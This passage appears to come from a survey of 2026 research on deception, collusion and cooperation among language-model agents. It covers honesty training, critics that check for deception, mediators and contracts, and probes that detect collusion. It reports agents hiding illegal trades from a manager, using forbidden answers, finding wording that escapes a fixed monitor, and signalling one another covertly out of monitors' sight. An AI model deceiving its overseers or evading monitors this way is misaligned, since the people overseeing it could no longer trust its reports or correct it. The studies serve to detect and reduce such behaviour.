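The study used seven open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. Before honesty training, single agents made the illegal trade in 35% of runs and teams in 68%. Agents that had traded hid the reason about 91% of the time in both settings, so teams deceived the manager more often mainly because they traded more often.

In ordinary honesty fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate written examples, such as an assistant disclosing a harmful instruction or admitting an earlier lie. The method that Onyame and colleagues propose, PACT, adds another stage. They train the smaller model in each family on the examples and then freeze it as a teacher. The student, which is usually a larger model that has already had the ordinary fine-tuning, writes its own answers to new prompts. At each point $s$ in an answer, training compares the probabilities that the student and the teacher give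 to every possible next token $v$, and adjusts the student to reduce

$$\sum_v \pi_{\text{student}}(v \mid s)\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{student}}(v \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(v \mid s)}.$$

The sum is zero when the student and teacher assign the same probabilities. Suppose a prompt asks whether the model lied earlier. If the student gives "No" a probability of 80% and "Yes" 20%, while the teacher gives "No" 10% and "Yes" 90%, the sum is about 1.36. The student therefore gets corrections on the evasions it would write itself, whereas fine-tuning only trains it on good answers that somebody else wrote.

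Fine-tuning alone reduced illegal trades from 35% to 24% of runs for single agents and from 68% to 37% for teams. Persistent deception, hiding the reason both in the report and under questioning, fell from 31% to 16% for single agents and from 62% to 30% for teams. PACT reduced it further, to 6% for single agents and 15% for teams.

The next table covers the most severe of five pressure scenarios. Each cell gives the rate before training, after fine-tuning and after PACT.

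| Instructions | Agents | Illegal trades | Persistent deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | One | 10% → 6% → 2% | 9% → 4% → 1% |
| Ethical | Three | 91% → 16% → 6% | 80% → 12% → 3% |
| Ruthless | One | 77% → 64% → 44% | 68% → 38% → 17% |
| Ruthless | Three | 96% → 80% → 55% | 87% → 62% → 37% |

PACT made teams much less likely to trade, but the teams that still traded often kept up the deception. Across all four sets of instructions in this scenario, they did so about 62% of the time, compared with 91% before training.

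PACT also did slightly worse than fine-tuning in one condition. When a team of small Llama models worked in a fixed order and faced a high risk of detection, the rate of illegal trades was 15% after fine-tuning and 20% after PACT. The models lost little ability, scoring at most 3.2 percentage points lower on any of three standard tests. Another language model judged whether the reports were deceptive, and a human checker agreed with it on all 700 sampled runs. But those runs all came from untrained models, so it's unclear whether the judge would detect subtler lies from trained ones.

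### Paying a critic for evidence

Lang and colleagues showed that training can favour deception when the evaluator sees only part of what an agent did. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds a critic that reads the whole record. The critic either reports no deception or names a deceptive act, quotes the evidence and explains how it supports the accusation. A separate model, the verifier, then scores the criticism. The critic receives $c$ for a correct accusation, 0 for correctly reporting no deception, and $-c$ for anything else. The agent receives its usual reward minus a penalty for each accusation the verifier accepts.

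In equilibrium, the critic gives the best-scoring verdict on every record the agent could produce, and the agent cannot gain by behaving differently. If the verifier is perfect and the penalty is large enough, both are honest. For example, if honest work earns 0.4 on average and cheating appears to earn 1, the average penalty for cheating must exceed 0.6. If the critic catches half of the cheating, the penalty for each instance it catches must exceed 1.2.

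Li and colleagues trained small models on three tasks. In a role-play, the agent has a hidden goal or has made a mistake that only it knows about, and a user asks about it. In a question-answering task, it has access to forbidden answers, and in an online shop it can use restricted tools. All the training with critics began from an agent that had already learned to deceive. These are the results for the largest agent, Qwen3-8B:

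| Training | Deceptive in role-play | Used forbidden answers | Answered correctly by allowed means | Shopped correctly by allowed means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for apparent success only | 31% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| With a critic that never changes | 97% | 25% | 38% | 81% |
| With a critic that keeps learning | 7% | 0% | 47% | 86% |

A critic with only 3 billion parameters did about as well as one the same size as the agent, provided that it kept learning.

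If the critic makes a false accusation, the verifier should reject it, so the critic loses points and the agent is not penalized. A missed deception does more damage because the agent is rewarded for it and learns to repeat it. This probably explains why results were poor with fixed critics. In some runs with a fixed monitor, deception fell at first, then rose sharply once the agent had found wording that escaped punishment.

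The verifier can also make mistakes, but Li and colleagues prove that honesty can survive them if the average score for any criticism is off by less than $c/2$ and the penalty is large enough. A false accusation then still scores worse than correctly reporting nothing wrong. Since wrongly accepting or rejecting an accusation changes its score by $2c$, the verifier can make such mistakes less than a quarter of the time.

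The full verifier rejected 9% of valid criticisms and accepted 2% of invalid ones. Without step-by-step reasoning, it rejected 87% of valid criticisms, and the agent used the forbidden answers almost every time. The agent also used them almost every time when Li and colleagues removed the check that quoted evidence appears in the record. The verifier then accepted 51% of invalid criticisms, so honest work presumably no longer protected the agent from penalties.

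However, these error rates are averages, and the theorem requires the error to stay below the limit for every possible record. An agent under training may find the unusual records on which the verifier is wrong. The experiments also trained one agent at a time, so they don't show whether a critic could detect a deception spread across several agents. Because the critic has to quote evidence, it may also have more trouble proving that an agent withheld information than proving that it lied.

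### Mediators, contracts and reputation

Other experiments leave the agents selfish and change the game. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told six language models to maximise their own points in four games, including the prisoner's dilemma. In the unmodified games, the recent models nearly always defected.

A mediator is a third party that moves on behalf of any player that delegates to it, following a plan that every player knows. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, the plan might be to cooperate if both players delegate and to defect if only one does. If both delegate, each gets 2. If one delegates and the other defects on its own, the mediator defects too, and the defector gets 0. A player also loses nothing by delegating when the other stays out, because the mediator then defects for it.

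A contract changes the payoffs instead. Suppose both players agree that anyone who defects on a cooperator must pay the cooperator 2 points. The defector then keeps 1 of its 3 points, which is less than the 2 it would get by cooperating, and the victim gets 1 instead of −1. Cooperating is then the better choice whatever the other player does. But somebody has to see who defected and collect the payment. A mediator avoids this by making the moves itself, so the players don't need to watch each other.

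The table shows what share of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved. The last column gives this share for a simulated population in which the best-scoring models become more common.

| Arrangement | All models equally common | After the best-scoring models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Changing partners, with records of partners and their past partners | 23% | not measured |
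| Changing partners, with each partner's own record | 32% | not measured |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

In theory, patient, rational players could cooperate fully under any of these arrangements, but universal defection is also an equilibrium. Reputation did worst, partly because the models used it badly. They cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record. Giving them more history made matters slightly worse. The records were always accurate, so the experiment did not test reputations built on noisy or false reports.

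The agents designed and voted on the mediators and contracts themselves. One good proposal was often enough for the whole group. Some of the older and smaller models had trouble delegating consistently, which helps explain why contracts did better than mediators until the weaker models became rare.

### A market with defectors

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) tests similar arrangements in a more complicated setting. Eighteen copies of DeepSeek-V3 barter three goods. Each agent produces one good but benefits only from consuming the other two, and it can take a partner's goods without delivering its own. After round 50, scripted agents that always defect enter in three waves, until there are 16 of them. The table gives the honest agents' average earnings.

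| Arrangement | Rounds 1–50, no scripted defectors | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Mediator that carries out trades | 359 | 1,556 |
| Agents can cut ties and find new partners | 339 | 1,352 |
| Regulator with escalating fines and suspensions | 318 | 1,288 |
| Messages only | 318 | 1,209 |
| Contracts with a penalty for breach | 271 | 1,130 |
| Public reputation scores | 283 | 1,105 |
| Court that charges a fee to hear complaints | 206 | 852 |
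| Agents can pay to punish others | 189 | 685 |

The mediator was the only arrangement in which earnings rose in every 50-round period, even as more defectors arrived. It charged no fee, and neither side could cheat once both had delegated to it.

Contracts were the best arrangement in CoopEval, but among the traders they did worse than messages alone. This may be because CoopEval's players voted on one contract for a simple game, whereas the traders had to negotiate a new one for each exchange. The traders rejected many proposals or let them lapse, and they broke 21% of the contracts that came due. With contracts, the volume of trade was less than a quarter of what it was with messages alone.

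Ng and Shen attribute the poor result for paid punishment to free-riding, since each agent would rather let another pay, but that can't be the whole explanation. If the agents had declined to punish, they should have earned about as much as with messages alone, yet they earned 41% less before any scripted defector arrived. They may have spent too much on punishing one another, as people sometimes did in the public-goods experiments.

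When Ng and Shen replaced the scripted defectors with language models told to sabotage the mediated market, the first version of the prompt raised honest agents' earnings by 14%. The strongest of six versions lowered them by 13%. Saboteurs given that version mentioned real trades and added claims about the traders' motives that nobody could check. Honest agents then traded less with one another, but the market survived. Each arrangement was run only once, so small differences mean little.

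Deposits can also deter cheating. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026), sellers could back their claims with a deposit. Markets with both deposits and reputations averaged about 462 transactions, compared with 357 for reputations alone. Deposits also discouraged cheating near the end of the game, when sellers have little left to gain from a good reputation.

### Punishing an act or blocking it

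*Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) compared punishment with prevention in a simulated town of ten agents, all running on a Grok model. The agents could work, talk and vote, but also steal, punch, intimidate and commit arson. In one condition, the software blocked the last four actions. In others, agents could report a crime, and the software punished the offender if the report was proven.

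Refusing the actions stopped every crime, but punishment had mixed effects. In one study, an agent called Anchor, whose profile told it to create conflict, committed 90% of the crimes. Crimes by all the other agents fell from 39 without enforcement to 18 with punishment, and to 9 when a signed record could prove every matching report. But total crimes rose from 191 to 267 and 260 respectively, because Anchor committed more.

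Victims reported few crimes in this study because they had to go to a police station to do so. When they could report from anywhere, the signed record proved 92% of reports, compared with 42% for witnesses alone. Anchor received 54 of the 57 punishments, and punished agents committed their next crime a median of one simulated hour later. Offenders also attacked the agents that had reported them.

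Anchor behaves much like a commitment type. In Sugaya and Wolitzky's theory, fines can restore cooperation among the rational agents without changing the behavior of agents that always defect, and roughly the same thing happened here. The objectors in the DeepMind case study had no power to punish, but this experiment suggests that punishment might not have stopped the most determined exploiters.

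Whether enforcement works also depends on who runs it. In another study, the agents belonged to three organisations, one of which ran the server and cheated. The server let through 71 crimes by that organisation's agents, upheld none of the 42 complaints against them, and upheld all 55 false reports against innocent agents. When each organisation checked every action for itself on a shared record, the same cheating produced no crimes and no false convictions in ten runs.

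Hyland-Wood and colleagues tested a protocol they had designed, gave the agents no means of attacking it, and ran each condition only three to five times. Blocking also works only for acts that software can recognise in advance, so it can stop a theft but can't detect whether a permitted message is misleading.

Reputation, fines, complaints and the choice of partners all require agents to have lasting identities, because otherwise a defector can return under a new name. A mediator or a block on certain actions can work without them, since it only has to handle the current exchange. This is inferred from how the arrangements work, as none of these experiments hid the agents' identities. Identifying a defector is also not always enough. In El Mir and colleagues' stag hunt, the agents soon spotted the liar but had no way to exclude it.

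### Agents that can read each other's code

A mediator cooperates on a player's behalf only if the other player has also delegated to it. Two programs could make the same conditional commitment without a mediator if each could read the other. In this setup, each player submits a program that receives the other's code and then chooses a move. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz called the result a program equilibrium in 2004.

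If both players in the earlier prisoner's dilemma submit the program "cooperate if the other program is identical to this one, and otherwise defect", they cooperate and each gets 2. A player that submits any other program gets at most 0, because the opponent's program defects, so neither gains by switching. They cooperate even though the game lasts only one round and they have no reputation to protect and nobody to punish them.

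This program is fragile, because a single extra space in the other's code makes it defect. In 2019, Caspar Oesterheld proposed a more robust one. With a small probability $\varepsilon$ it simply cooperates. Otherwise it simulates how the other program would play against it and copies that move. In this game, the other player's cooperation is worth 3 and one's own cooperation costs 1. Against Oesterheld's program, a program that cooperates with probability $x$ therefore earns

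$$3\big(\varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)x\big) - x = 3\varepsilon + (2-3\varepsilon)x.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, always defecting earns 0.15 and always cooperating earns 2, so cooperating is the best response. Two copies of the program simulate each other in a chain that has a 5% chance of ending at each step, so it lasts 20 steps on average.

Vojtěch Kovařík, Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer showed in 2023 that simulation can help even if only one player can simulate the other and must give up some of its payoff to do so. Both players can gain if the only obstacle is a lack of trust in the simulated player, though in some other games both end up worse off. In the same year, Oesterheld, Conitzer and others proved that agents can reach the same cooperative outcomes without seeing each other's code if they see a single number that measures how similar they are. Simple learning programs cooperated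 this way in experiments.

Large language models don't yet meet the assumptions of the full theory. Most of a model's "code" is billions of numerical weights, and nobody can reliably predict its behaviour in a new situation by reading them. Simulating the model avoids that problem but requires its weights, prompt, memory and tools, which companies often keep private. The other agent would also need proof that the system it simulated was the one it was dealing with. Even an exact copy might act differently because of random sampling, or because it recognised the simulation. Tewolde and colleagues leave tests of such games to future work.

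### Looking for collusion inside the models

Researchers can learn something from a model's internals without predicting everything it will do. A probe is a small classifier trained to detect a pattern in a model's internal numerical activity as it writes. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026) ran a probe on every agent in a group and combined the scores. They trained the probes on committee discussions in which some members were told to collude, then tested them on blackjack games in which players secretly signalled the card count.

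For each of four open models, the best way of combining the probe scores reached an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00 on the blackjack games. AUROC is the chance that a random colluding group scores higher than a random honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A Claude Sonnet model that read the transcripts caught only 11 of 20 colluding groups, even when given examples. The probes transferred only partly to settings where agents colluded without instructions. In one of these settings, the agents stated their coordination openly in just 2 of 229 cases, so a monitor that reads only messages would have had little evidence of collusion.

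However, a high score may not mean that a probe detects the decision to collude. In the original tests, every colluder had been instructed to collude, and no honest agent had. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, added agents that received the same instruction and refused. The published probe couldn't distinguish them from colluders (AUROC 0.46). Another detector flagged 85% of the refusers and 88% of the colluders. A monitor like this might reveal that somebody is trying to organise collusion, but it would also flag agents that refused.

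Mohsin and Rahman trained a better probe that separated the two groups perfectly, but its AUROC fell to 0.61 when they removed the instruction from the model's input. They then let agents with identical prompts choose whether to collude. A probe trained on those choices reached an AUROC of 0.73 without the instruction, which suggests that the decision leaves some trace. Probes also detected agents that had acquired a collusive goal through training and received no instruction, with an AUROC of 0.995.

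The probe trained on free choices caught 45% of attempts when its threshold allowed false alarms in 1% of honest groups. If 100 of 100,000 groups were colluding, the probe would catch about 45 of them and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so only about 4% of its alarms would be correct. It could help investigators decide where to look, but it would be a poor basis for automatic punishment.

### When cooperation harms outsiders

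Arrangements that help agents trust one another can also help them collude. If the players are competing shops, a mediator or an enforceable contract could hold their cartel together, and a public record of everyone's actions would help them police it. Tewolde and colleagues warn of this risk, but none of their four games includes a customer who loses when the players cooperate. A high score in these games therefore can't show whether an arrangement would be good for anyone outside the group. A cartel could also choose its own mediator or contract, as the players in these games did.

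Outsiders can use rules against collusion too. *Institutional AI* (2026) reports an experiment with simulated firms that could divide markets between them. The firms colluded less when a system enforced published rules during the game than when they had no rules or only a prompt prohibiting collusion.

Honesty training may carry less of this risk, since the training in *When Agents Collude* made teams more truthful to a manager outside the group. But it would not stop every cartel, because sellers can keep prices high without lying if they match one another's prices from a public list.
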